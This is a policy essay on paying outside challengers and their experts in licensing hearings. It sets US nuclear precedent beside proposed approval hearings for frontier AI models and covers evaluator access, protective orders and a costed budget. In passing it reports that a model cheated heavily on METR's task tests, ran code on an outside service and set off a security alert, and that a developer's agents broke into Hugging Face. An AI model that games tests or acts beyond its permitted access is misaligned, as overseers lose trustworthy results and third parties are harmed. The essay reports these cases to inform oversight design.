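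| A fixed copy of the version awaiting approval | To make sure both sides test the same thing | The design in the application, which changes by formal amendment |
| Test logs, including failed attempts | To check how hard the developer tried | The applicant's calculations and input data |
| Computing power and an isolated network | To repeat and extend the tests safely | Computing to rerun a flood or accident model |
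| Specialists in software attacks and AI testing | To design tests and interpret the results | Hydrologists, structural engineers and other specialists |
| Several weeks of access | To build new tests and rerun failed ones | Several weeks to study the application |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into three levels. At the lowest level, the evaluator can question the model, read its step-by-step reasoning, switch off its filters and use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. At the middle level, the evaluator can retrain the model on other data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest level, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

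The lowest level would allow a basic check of the Critical rating. Retraining would be a stronger test, because it can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried the highest level on a closed commercial model.

A challenge to an AI approval needs specialists, records and time, as a challenge to a reactor licence does. It also needs access to the model. Reactor applicants keep some calculations secret, but the physics behind them is in textbooks. An expert has to run GPT-5.6 Sol to find out what it will do with a browser's source code, and OpenAI controls the copy she needs.

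Models also change faster than reactors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may alter a model significantly during a 20-day evaluation just before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes how a company can change the risk without changing the model, for instance by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. A presiding officer would therefore have to order the developer to preserve the contested version and decide how large a later change must be to reopen the case.

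Some evidence would also be dangerous to publish. The most convincing proof that Sol is Critical would be a working attack by Sol on a current browser, but the expert could not file it in a public docket. She would have to warn the browser's maker and give the proof to the presiding officer under seal. Running the tests is also risky. When the UK institute gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

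### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have usually had less access than a challenger would need. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access available to the public.

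METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to estimate how many hours of human work a software task could involve before Sol's success rate fell to 50%. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A lawyer could use these weaknesses to challenge an expert witness who relied on such results.

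METR disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit later investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken in July into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the investigation draws on the researchers' report.

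Access improved in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun to give METR access like an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI offered model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code and evaluation data, depending on the evaluation. Mother Jones reported that the Apollo agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and to choose which staff the assessors may speak to.

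These arrangements also cover more than a release hearing might. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If a regulator considers only the finished model, an expert may test it thoroughly and still miss what the developer did with earlier versions.

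### Finding an expert who does not depend on the developer

For the Critical rating, the challenger needs people who can write software attacks and people who can measure what a language model does. The first group is easier to hire, because companies already pay outside specialists to break into their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the second group as small and says that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors, so the paper proposes barring only lead auditors from holding direct shares and asking everyone else to disclose theirs.

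In other fields, auditors may regard a client that provides 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an AI evaluator could find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and rules out holding equity in the developer.

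An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to its models. A researcher who testified against OpenAI, for example, might reasonably worry about getting access to its next model. That worry could deter good witnesses even if no developer ever retaliated. People who have already tested the model may also have signed confidentiality agreements, and might be able to testify only if the developer consents or the presiding officer orders it.

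A licensing regime would probably worsen the shortage of experts at first, because the regulator would hire from the same pool. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. It suggests that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, although it describes its estimates as rough. A residents' group offering temporary work would compete with the government and with companies that can pay in shares.

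### How a protective order could admit an expert

A protective order lets named people see confidential material, with penalties if they disclose it. The developer would first identify what it wants to keep secret and explain why. The challenger would name its expert, and the developer could object, for example because the expert also advised a competitor. If the presiding officer approved her, she would sign an undertaking and read the material under controlled conditions. She would then file a full report under seal and a shorter version for the public, and testify about the confidential parts in a closed session.

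American tribunals already use such orders. Nuclear licensing boards issue them for vendors' proprietary reports. Under the model order for patent cases in the federal court for the Northern District of California, experts read source code on a secured computer without internet access. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's side searched training data on machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024 its lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results, though the lawyers had no reason to think it was deliberate. An expert who has to work on the developer's machines should at least insist on keeping backups.

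The great advantage of a protective order over the agreements evaluators sign today is that the presiding officer would settle disputes about secrecy. OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions. Apollo's newer terms are better, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a protective order, the expert could give the decision-maker all her evidence, even if the public saw only part of it.

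Practical safeguards exist too. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site document rooms, temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator opens. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a "clean room" like those used in company mergers, where a separate team studies sensitive data in isolation, along with liability and professional sanctions for breaches. These measures would partly address Anthropic's concern that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

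But a protective order only governs who may see the material the developer must produce. The disclosure rules for reactor hearings mainly cover documents, not three weeks of access to a running model, so a law on AI hearings would have to give the challenger's expert a right to test the model. The expert might also need a security clearance to see classified test results, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may keep some information from foreign nationals. The challenger's members could not read the sealed evidence, so they might have to rely on their expert and lawyer when deciding whether to settle.

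#### California's review of catastrophe models

California's insurance department has already had to decide how outsiders may inspect a private computer model. Home insurers need the insurance commissioner's approval for their rates, and consumer groups can contest an application. A rule that took effect around the start of 2025 lets insurers set their overall rates using wildfire catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible fires and estimate the losses from each. Previously, insurers had to rely on past losses. Specialist companies own most of these models and treat much of their contents as trade secrets.

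The department reviews a model in a separate procedure, called a "pre-application required information determination", before insurers rely on the model in their applications. Members of the public can ask to take part and can see confidential material if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Consumer Watchdog, a group that often contests rates, objected that the rule would let insurers justify higher prices with secret models. It pointed to the 1988 ballot measure that created the rate-approval system and opened insurers' filings to the public. In July 2025 the department finished its first review of a wildfire model, which came from the data company Verisk.

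A regulator can evidently let outsiders examine a commercial model without publishing it. Reviewing the model separately should also save money, because a consumer group can study it once instead of starting again with every insurer that uses it. An AI regulator could likewise review a frontier model separately when many companies build it into their products.

The precedent is weaker on testing. An expert can compare a wildfire model's results with real fires and with other companies' models, while Sol's rating concerns an attack that may never have happened. Leaking a method for attacking browsers could also hurt millions of people, whereas a leaked wildfire model would cost its owner money. And catastrophe models change slowly enough for a review of several months to stay useful, but frontier models may not.

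### A budget for one challenge

Standard tests of AI systems are fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees to model providers. In *Video2World* (2026), nine set-ups, including some that used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each attempted 222 tasks. All the attempts together cost about $9,700, or roughly $5 each. But *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that even a few hundred dollars per test adds up over dozens of runs.

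Longer tests cost more. In *FutureSim* (2026), each simulation run cost about $50 with one cheaper model and $150 with another. The researchers used subscriptions for the leading closed models and thought that paying by usage might have cost around ten times as much. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would cost about $1.05 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

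The budget below is for the contention about Sol's Critical rating. The low case covers two people who check OpenAI's records and repeat some of its tests. The high case covers six people who build their own tests over four months, which is the staffing thezvi reports for Apollo's work inside OpenAI. Everything else in the table is an assumption, including the hourly rates, which do not come from published fees. A month is 160 working hours.

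| Item | Low assumption | Low cost | High assumption | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | 2 people for 1.5 months each at $150 an hour | $72,000 | 6 people for 4 months each at $300 an hour | $1,152,000 |
| Computing and model fees | 200 attempts at $50 | $10,000 | 1,000 attempts at $250 | $250,000 |
| Secure workspace, travel and background checks | Lump sum | $5,000 | Lump sum | $60,000 |
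| Retesting after one model update | 40 staff hours and 50 attempts | $8,500 | 320 staff hours and 200 attempts | $146,000 |
| **Total** | | **$95,500** | | **$1,608,000** |

In the low case, each person has 20 working days for testing and 10 for written testimony. If all 200 attempts at one kind of task failed, the expert could say with 95% confidence that the success rate in her set-up was below about 1.5%. If all 1,000 attempts failed, that limit would fall to 0.3%. In either case, she might spend the whole budget and end up supporting OpenAI's claim. The result would be useful to the regulator, but a group with little money might regret paying for it.

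Staff costs make up more than three quarters of both totals, so a developer that gave the expert free use of the model would cut the bill by less than a fifth. The price of an attempt is the weakest assumption, because a search that runs for days could cost thousands of dollars. At $2,500 an attempt, the high total would rise to about $4.3 million.

The budget leaves out legal fees, and in some countries the challenger also risks being ordered to pay the other side's (an adverse costs order). For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian specialists, including lawyers and consumer advocates, about litigation over automated decisions. The paper lists adverse costs orders among the known barriers to such litigation, and better funding among the most urgent needs.

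If a challenge had to pass an admission test like the one in nuclear licensing, much of this spending would also come at the start, when the expert might have only the published system card to work from.

### Whether AI tools and public access make scrutiny cheaper

Anyone can pay to test most leading AI models once they are on sale, which is not true of nuclear reactors. Researchers can also share their testing software. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Inspect, a testing framework from the UK institute, to test AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. It ran the tests through ordinary commercial access, with a spending limit on each run. AI agents can also read thousands of pages of logs much faster than a person can.

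For some contentions, these savings could make an AI case cheaper than a nuclear one. If a developer claims that its safeguards block help with cyberattacks, one reproducible bypass is strong evidence against that claim. A skilled tester might find one for a few thousand dollars. The government's June dispute with Anthropic over Fable was about this kind of bypass.

Public access is much less useful for testing Sol's underlying ability. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. If the public version fails to produce an attack, the tester may not know whether the model couldn't produce one or a filter stopped it. OpenAI offers versions with fewer safeguards to security professionals, but it decides whom to admit. If approval came before release, testers would have no public version to examine when the hearing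 began.

AI tools also make too many mistakes for an expert witness to rely on them unchecked. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. An expert who testifies under oath would have to check any AI agent's findings herself. A protective order would probably also stop her from uploading sealed logs to an outside AI service, so she would need an approved model on a secure machine.

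Even if AI tools halved the staff hours, the high total would be about $984,000 and the low total $56,500. The developer would have the same tools and probably far more computing power to run them.

Outside scrutiny should be cheapest for open-weight models, because an expert can download one, retrain it and examine its internal workings without asking permission. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop their methods on open models before transferring them to closed ones. Even with an open model, the expert would need the developer's cooperation to see the logs of the developer's own safety tests.

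## The case against paying challengers

Opponents of intervenor funding doubt that it is worth paying for a third opinion from an expert whom residents hired to disagree. When residents challenge a flood estimate, for example, the company's consultant has already produced it and an agency engineer, whose job is to protect the public, has checked it. A report from the residents' hydrologist costs money, and so do the company's and the agency's responses. Taxpayers finance one side of a local dispute if the government covers her fee, and the applicant's customers probably do if the applicant covers it. No fund can help every group that applies, so an official also has to decide which critics deserve the money.

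Opponents of paying challengers have mostly won in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted most of these objections in 1976. Two federal appeals courts then held that an agency needed permission from Congress to pay intervenors, and in 1992 Congress included a lasting ban on such payments in a spending law.

### The Comptroller General's opinion

By 1974 several groups had asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to pay their lawyers and technical experts. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976) estimated that expert witnesses in a complicated agency case could easily cost $40,000 to $50,000, on top of more than $100,000 for attorneys. In November 1974 the commission said it was "tentatively inclined" to think it had the power to pay. The Senate had voted to authorise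 payments for three years, but negotiators from the two chambers had just dropped the provision, saying that the commission had cases pending on the subject and that nothing in the Atomic Energy Act appeared to rule out reimbursement.

Two court rulings in 1975 made the commission's power look less certain. In *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society*, the Supreme Court held that courts cannot make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers unless a statute allows it. In *Turner v. FCC*, an appeals court applied the same principle to a federal agency that had been asked to make one party pay the other's legal costs. The NRC, which had taken over reactor licensing that January, commissioned a study from the Washington law firm Boasberg, Hewes, Klores and Kass, *Policy issues raised by intervenor requests for financial assistance in NRC proceedings*. It also asked the Comptroller General,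 who audits federal spending for Congress, whether it could legally pay intervenors.

In *Costs of intervention* (19 February 1976), the Comptroller General concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could help pay intervenors' costs. He reasoned that the two court cases were about forcing one party to pay another, whereas the NRC would be spending its own budget, which Congress had provided as a lump sum for "necessary expenses". In his view, only the NRC could judge whether helping an intervenor was necessary to its work.

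But he described the test for payment in two ways. In one passage, the NRC could pay if it could not reach a required decision without helping people "whose participation is essential to dispose of the matter before it". A few pages later, it could pay people who could not afford to take part if the law required their participation or if their participation was "necessary to represent adequately opposing points of view". The residents by the river would almost certainly fail the first test, because the NRC can always rule on a flood estimate with evidence from only the company and the staff. They might well pass the second if nobody else at the hearing planned to argue that the estimate was too low.

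The Comptroller General also considered alternatives to giving intervenors money. The NRC could simplify its procedures and make documents easier to obtain, but it could not assign its engineers to help a party that opposed an application or pay for an independent public counsel outside the agency. He took no position on whether paying intervenors was a good idea, and advised Congress to set the terms itself.

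### The NRC's refusal in November 1976

The NRC announced its decision on 12 November 1976. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977) sets out the majority's reasons in detail, although the journal favoured funding. The majority adopted the stricter of the two tests and said it could not picture a case that would meet it. It added that unelected officials should not settle such a policy question without guidance from Congress.

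The majority decided not to ask Congress for a broader power. It doubted that funded intervenors would contribute much more to individual licensing cases than unfunded ones already did. It said that knowledge of reactor safety was well advanced, that the rules for ordinary commercial reactors were comprehensive, and that an expert staff examined each application diligently. It also argued that funding would inevitably delay licensing and might cost several million dollars. The majority expected some trouble in administering a programme but thought the agency could solve it.

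The first of these points is harder to answer than it may look. If a group found a problem without public money, that is evidence that groups can manage without it, so a list of such problems does not show that funding is needed. Supporters would have to show how many more problems intervenors would find if somebody paid them, and in 1976 nobody knew.

The majority was less sure about rulemakings, where the NRC sets general rules instead of deciding on one plant. It conceded that outsiders were more likely to contribute something useful there, because the issues were broader and newer. But a group can also concentrate its money on one rulemaking instead of fighting plant by plant, and the national organisations that usually took part were richer than local residents. If such an organisation asked for help, the majority argued, it had probably chosen to spend its own money on something else.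 The majority saw no need for outside experts in enforcement cases either, because the issues were usually narrow and the staff already opposed the company.

The NRC made one exception, for its proceeding on whether ordinary reactors could use fuel containing plutonium on a large scale. The majority was sure it would assemble an adequate record without outside help, but thought the breadth of the proceeding, the novelty of many of the issues and the profound effect of the decision justified paying participants who could not afford to take part. The NRC asked Congress for $200,000, a little over $1 million in today's money, and began taking applications before Congress had acted. The proceeding ended early, in December 1977, after President Carter decided to put off commercial use of plutonium.

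One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, dissented and wanted to pay intervenors case by case. On 3 December, three weeks after the refusal, the Comptroller General contradicted the majority's narrow reading of the law. He told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that by "essential" he had not meant indispensable, and that an agency could pay a participant if it reasonably expected them to contribute substantially to a full and fair decision. The NRC did not reverse itself, and its policy reasons for refusing had never depended on the stricter test.

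### *Greene County* and *Goyan*

The first important court case began with a high-voltage power line in Greene County, New York. The county planning board and other intervenors asked the Federal Power Commission, which licensed the line, to cover their costs. The commission refused in January 1976, saying that "these intervenors are protecting their own interests" and that taxpayers or the utility's customers would have to pay.

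In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1977), the full Second Circuit sided with the commission by five votes to three. It held that the Federal Power Act did not authorise the payments and that a court's reading of the statute prevailed over the Comptroller General's. The judges also counted it against the Comptroller General that he had loosened his conditions for payment within a year although the statutes had not changed, and they thought that Congress should set such conditions.

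Chief Judge Irving Kaufman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the problem of choosing whom to pay. "All interested individuals can claim, with utmost sincerity, to represent the 'public'", he wrote, so somebody has to choose among them. He thought that in a democracy, elected representatives should decide how. His argument supports opponents of funding, but he thought public funding had become necessary and wanted Congress to provide it.

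Less than two months after the ruling, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration nonetheless concluded that it had an implied power to pay intervenors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *NOAA Finds Implicit Authority to Assist Intervenors* (1977). The next year, meat packers tried to stop the Department of Agriculture from funding a participant in a rulemaking. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1978), a federal court in Washington thought they would probably lose, because the intervenors in *Greene County* had been trying to make an unwilling agency pay.

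By January 1980 even the NRC was considering a pilot programme to fund intervenors. A House committee had said that the agency's budget for the year included no money for them, and the NRC asked whether that statement barred the programme. The Comptroller General's *Financial Assistance to Intervenors in Proceedings of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) concluded that it did not, because a committee's report does not bind an agency and Congress would have to put a ban in the spending act itself. The Comptroller General also warned that agencies which ignore such reports risk "strained relations with the Congress", and suggested that the NRC might be wise to wait.

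In October 1979 the FDA set aside $250,000 for a trial programme to fund participants in its proceedings. A board of FDA officials would choose the recipients, considering what each applicant could contribute, whether anyone else would represent the same interest, and whether the applicant was competent and could afford to take part without help. Pacific Legal Foundation, a Californian group that often appeared in FDA proceedings, sued to stop the programme. It argued that the FDA had no authority to spend money this way, that the programme could waste money, and that the payments would bias the record. It also complained about groups that claimed to speak for the public but could not get the public to donate.

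The foundation lost at trial in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1980), in the US District Court for the District of Maryland. The judge gave weight to the FDA's reading of its own statute and noted that Congress had known about the programme when it approved the agency's budget. A Fourth Circuit panel reversed the ruling by two votes to one in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1981). Congress had expressly authorised this kind of payment in at least three statutes and had repeatedly declined to extend it to all agencies, so the panel would not infer that the FDA had the power. It held that whether to pay was "a decision for the Congress and not the FDA or this Court".

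When deciding whether the foundation had standing, the panel accepted part of the argument about cost. It found that the foundation would have to spend more time and money monitoring the programme and responding to the participants the programme brought in. Paying one group can therefore make a hearing more expensive for another group that receives no funding.

The *Goyan* ruling binds federal courts in only five states, though one of them is Maryland, where the NRC and the FDA have their headquarters. An agency that tried the FDA's approach today would probably find it even harder to defend, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Such deference had helped the FDA at trial.

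Neither court held that paying challengers was unconstitutional or unwise. A law on AI hearings could authorise the payments in a sentence or two. Without that authorisation, an AI regulator that started a fund out of its general budget would probably lose in court.

### The 1992 ban on NRC payments

Congress enacted the kind of ban the Comptroller General had described in October 1992, as section 502 of the energy and water spending act, Public Law 102-377. The section bars using the act's money to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate, parties intervening in regulatory or adjudicatory proceedings" that the act funds. Most conditions in a spending act expire with the money, but this one also covers "subsequent" energy and water acts.

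The ban still appears to be in force. *Costs and fees of parties*, in the U.S. Code, included it in June 2025 with no sign of a repeal. Figures from the Congressional Research Service show that Congress has kept passing regular energy and water acts, the latest for the 2026 budget year, and Holt and Normand (2024), in *Energy and Water Development*, list the NRC among the agencies these acts fund. So the NRC could not use its ordinary budget to repeat its 1980 plan, even if it wanted to. Paying challengers from the applicant's fees would probably not avoid the ban, because the NRC spends its fee income under the same acts.

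Congress passed a separate law in 1980 that makes agencies reimburse the costs, including expert witnesses and engineering reports, of small parties who defeat them in some formal hearings. It would not help the residents either, because it excludes cases about granting or renewing a licence.

Whether the 1992 ban would apply to AI hearings depends on which agency holds them. A different spending act funds the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so the ban does not apply to it. The energy and water acts do fund most of the Department of Energy, where the Blumenthal and Hawley bill of 2025 would put a testing programme for advanced AI. If Congress added contested hearings to that programme and wanted to pay challengers from the department's budget, it would have to lift the ban for those hearings.

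### Delay

In the 1970s, reactor companies complained that repeated objections and lawsuits put investors off by making it too uncertain whether a plant would ever run. The argument now also concerns climate change and electricity demand. *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings* (Norman and Burns, 2024), by a policy adviser at the think tank Third Way and a former NRC chairman, describes a hearing that the Atomic Energy Act required for every new reactor, even if nobody objected. For Hermes, a small reactor planned by Kairos Power, this formality added four months and about $500,000. That cost is the NRC's estimate of 1,500 staff hours multiplied by its hourly fee of $321, and excludes whatever Kairos spent on its own preparations.

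If a hearing with no opponent costs that much, a hearing against a well-funded opponent presumably costs more. But Norman and Burns wanted Congress to abolish only the uncontested hearing, and they cited a former NRC official who said the change would not affect anyone who wanted to request a hearing. The Hermes hearing also took place after the staff had finished their review, so it added four months to the schedule. Under the NRC's new rule, contested hearings run alongside the review. If both finish on time, a funded challenge to a reactor might raise costs without delaying the decision.

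The government's early access to a model lasts at most 30 days, so an AI hearing would have little time to run alongside it. On the NRC's proposed timetable for its most complex cases, a hearing on GPT-5.6 that opened on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI gave the model to its first partners, would end on 18 February 2027. OpenAI has already released its next flagship model. People who oppose AI licensing argue that such delays would hand the market to foreign developers and to large companies that can afford to wait. Delay could also harm safety by keeping a model that finds software flaws from the people who repair them.

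These are mainly arguments against long hearings before a release, whoever pays for the experts. But funding is harder to separate from the hearings than its supporters sometimes assume, because paying for experts will help more contentions pass the admission test and so produce some hearings that would not otherwise have taken place. A few extra months may matter little for a reactor that will run for 60 years, but for a model that its developer will replace within the year, the regulator would need a much shorter procedure or would have to let the release go ahead while the hearing continued.

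Poorly prepared intervenors, like those the NRC's commissioners recalled in the Oconee case, also cause delay. An expert could have told some of those groups to drop weak points before the hearing began.

### How far the other objections apply to AI

The 1976 majority relied on three facts about nuclear power: engineers understood the technology, the rules were detailed, and the agency had a large expert staff. The majority may have been too confident even then. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in an ordinary commercial reactor of the kind the majority had called well understood. The staff's diligence had not prevented the accident, though nobody can say that a funded intervenor would have.

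None of the three facts holds for frontier AI in the United States. The field is still immature, and METR could not produce a robust estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could manage. The government keeps its review framework secret, so staff have no published rules to apply. The staff also have far less funding. The Commerce Department's centre has $10 million a year, while Congress gave the NRC $363 million for 1980, before adjusting for 46 years of inflation. Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to what the majority had in mind, since it tests models itself and publishes some of the results, but it does not license anything.

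Frontier AI has much more in common with the plutonium proceeding. The issues are broad, many are new, and a wrong decision could affect people everywhere. On the majority's own reasoning, that is an argument for paying, but a limited one, because the majority wanted to pay for a single rulemaking that would settle policy for the whole industry and still refused to pay in licensing cases. The nearest AI equivalent would be a proceeding to decide what counts as a "Critical" hacking ability, or how many failed attempts a developer must report before it can claim a model lacks one. Experts could argue about that once instead of at every model release. Adjusted for inflation, the $200,000 of 1976 would pay for the low-cost study of Sol's rating about 12 times over, but not for the high-cost one.

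A better argument against paying challengers is that the money should first go to building a competent staff at the regulator. The high-cost study, at about $1.6 million, would use 16% of the centre's annual budget, and a challenger's fund would compete for scarce testers with a regulator that has hardly begun to hire. Putting staff first seems reasonable, but the argument gets weaker as the staff grows. It also assumes that officials will let the staff publish what they find, which the centre no longer does.

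The complaint about private causes applies less to AI than it did to the power line. Residents who fight a pylon near their homes may be protecting the value of their houses as well as the landscape. A group worried that a model will help criminals attack hospitals has no comparable private stake, which is also why it would struggle to show standing. But some AI challengers would have commercial motives. A rival developer could gain a lot by delaying a competitor's release for a month, and might support a friendly non-profit to do it. A fund would therefore have to make applicants disclose their donors.

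The majority's remark about national organisations also has some force, because several AI safety groups have wealthy backers and could pay for an expert if they made it a priority. A disability group that wants to question a robotaxi company's figures usually could not. The FDA asked whether applicants to its programme could afford to take part without funding, and an AI fund could do the same. Pacific Legal Foundation's jibe about donations is weaker, because people rarely give money to prevent a small risk to themselves, even when the same risk is large across the whole population.

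Kaufman's worry about selection may be more serious for AI than it was for power lines. Most people who contest a reactor want a safer plant or no plant, but people who might contest an AI release disagree about what the danger is. Some fear cyberattacks or human extinction, others care about children, jobs or discrimination, and some would argue that the government is holding back a useful product. All of them can sincerely claim to represent the public, so a fund that paid only the people worried about harm would be taking sides. The officials who chose whom to pay might also work for the government that had negotiated the release with the developer, which would give them a reason to prefer mild critics. Groups that hoped for another grant the following year would have a reason to soften their criticism.

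## The case for paying challengers, and the ways it has been done

In 1976, Victor Gilinsky, a physicist who had been a member of the NRC for less than two years, dissented from its refusal to pay intervenors. He argued from what he had seen inside the agency. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, he wrote that outsiders had sometimes pushed the NRC into action it needed to take. By disputing the staff's public positions, they had often given commissioners a view of an issue that the commissioners would otherwise have lacked. He expected the resulting tension to improve the agency's decisions "not infrequently".

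Gilinsky thought the majority's legal test for payment was "forbidding", but he believed some groups could pass it and wanted rules that would let them apply immediately. He also wanted Congress to authorise payments in licensing, rulemaking and enforcement cases. His testimony carries some weight because he was a commissioner and had no expert who needed paying. But his colleagues, who had seen the same agency at work, doubted that money would add much.

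### What a second expert adds

Supporters of funding argue that a hearing is supposed to test each side's evidence against the other's, which can happen only if both sides can afford to produce some. The downstream residents' lawyer can cross-examine the company's hydrologist and perhaps catch him in a contradiction, but she cannot offer the judges a different flood estimate. If the only estimates come from the company and from staff who have accepted the company's method, the judges have little to compare.

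A challenger's expert can catch errors that staff reviewers miss, although opponents argue that the staff already provide the test. Staff reviewers mainly check whether an application meets the rules, while a challenger's expert looks for ways it could be wrong. Reviewers also start from the company's own documents, and may have the same training as the company's engineers and use the same computer models. If they share a false assumption with the engineers, they can check the arithmetic for months without noticing it.

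Regulators may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the operator and regulators of the Fukushima nuclear plant had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. Neither had made sure that the plant was ready for one before the 2011 accident. A hydrologist working for local residents would have had good reason to raise the danger in public, though her challenge might still have failed. The case is better evidence that regulators can fail in this way than that paid challengers would stop them.

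Supporters also appeal to fairness. The Atomic Energy Act entitles people affected by a licence to a hearing, but supporters argue that this right means little to someone who cannot pay for the evidence the hearing requires. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning for criminal trials in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), holding that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist if his sanity is likely to be a significant issue. But Ake faced execution, and American courts have not extended the principle to people who contest a licence. Supporters who want funding for hearings like the NRC's therefore need to make this argument to a legislature.

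Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) note in *Powering Participation*, a survey of state programmes, that utilities can recover the cost of their lawyers and experts through the prices they charge. Customers therefore have to finance the case for a price rise. Using money from those same prices to pay a consumer group gives customers some evidence on their own side. This argument is weaker for an AI developer, whose customers can usually go elsewhere.

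#### Ayres and Braithwaite on capture

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, made a more general argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by prosecuting them at every opportunity. But the long relationships that make cooperation possible also make it easier for a company to win the regulator over, a problem scholars call capture.

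Their remedy, which they called tripartism, was to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. A company that had captured the regulator would then have to win over the group as well.

Companies could capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. A group that grew too friendly with the industry, or stopped representing its members, could lose its role to a rival.

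These powers are of little use to a group that cannot pay somebody to read the files, so the theory seems to need some form of funding. Gilinsky wanted help for groups that brought evidence to particular proceedings, but the theory supports funding a group with a permanent seat at the table, which needs a steady income and staff who know the industry. Having both makes the group harder to replace, because a rival would have neither.

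### Four ways of paying

The programmes below differ most in when a group finds out what it will get.

| Programme | Who pays | When the group learns the amount | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, utility cases | The utility, and through it the customers | After the final decision | Financial hardship and a substantial contribution to the decision |
| Canada, nuclear licensing | The nuclear industry, through fees | Usually before the hearing | Local interest, Indigenous or local knowledge, or relevant expertise |
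| New York, energy siting | The developer, through a fee | Before or during the proceeding | A local role and a useful plan for spending the money |
| Ontario, 1989 to 1996 | The applicant | Before the hearing | Need, and a public interest that nobody else adequately represents |

### California's cost awards

California reimburses intervenors after the case is over, under sections 1801 to 1812 of its Public Utilities Code. Westbrook and colleagues describe the procedure. A group files a notice that it intends to claim within 30 days of the prehearing conference, where the judge and the parties plan the case. It has to show that taking part would be a significant financial hardship. An individual does this with financial documents, but an organisation can argue that each member has little money at stake compared with the cost of the case, so a consumer group can qualify even if it has plenty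 of money.

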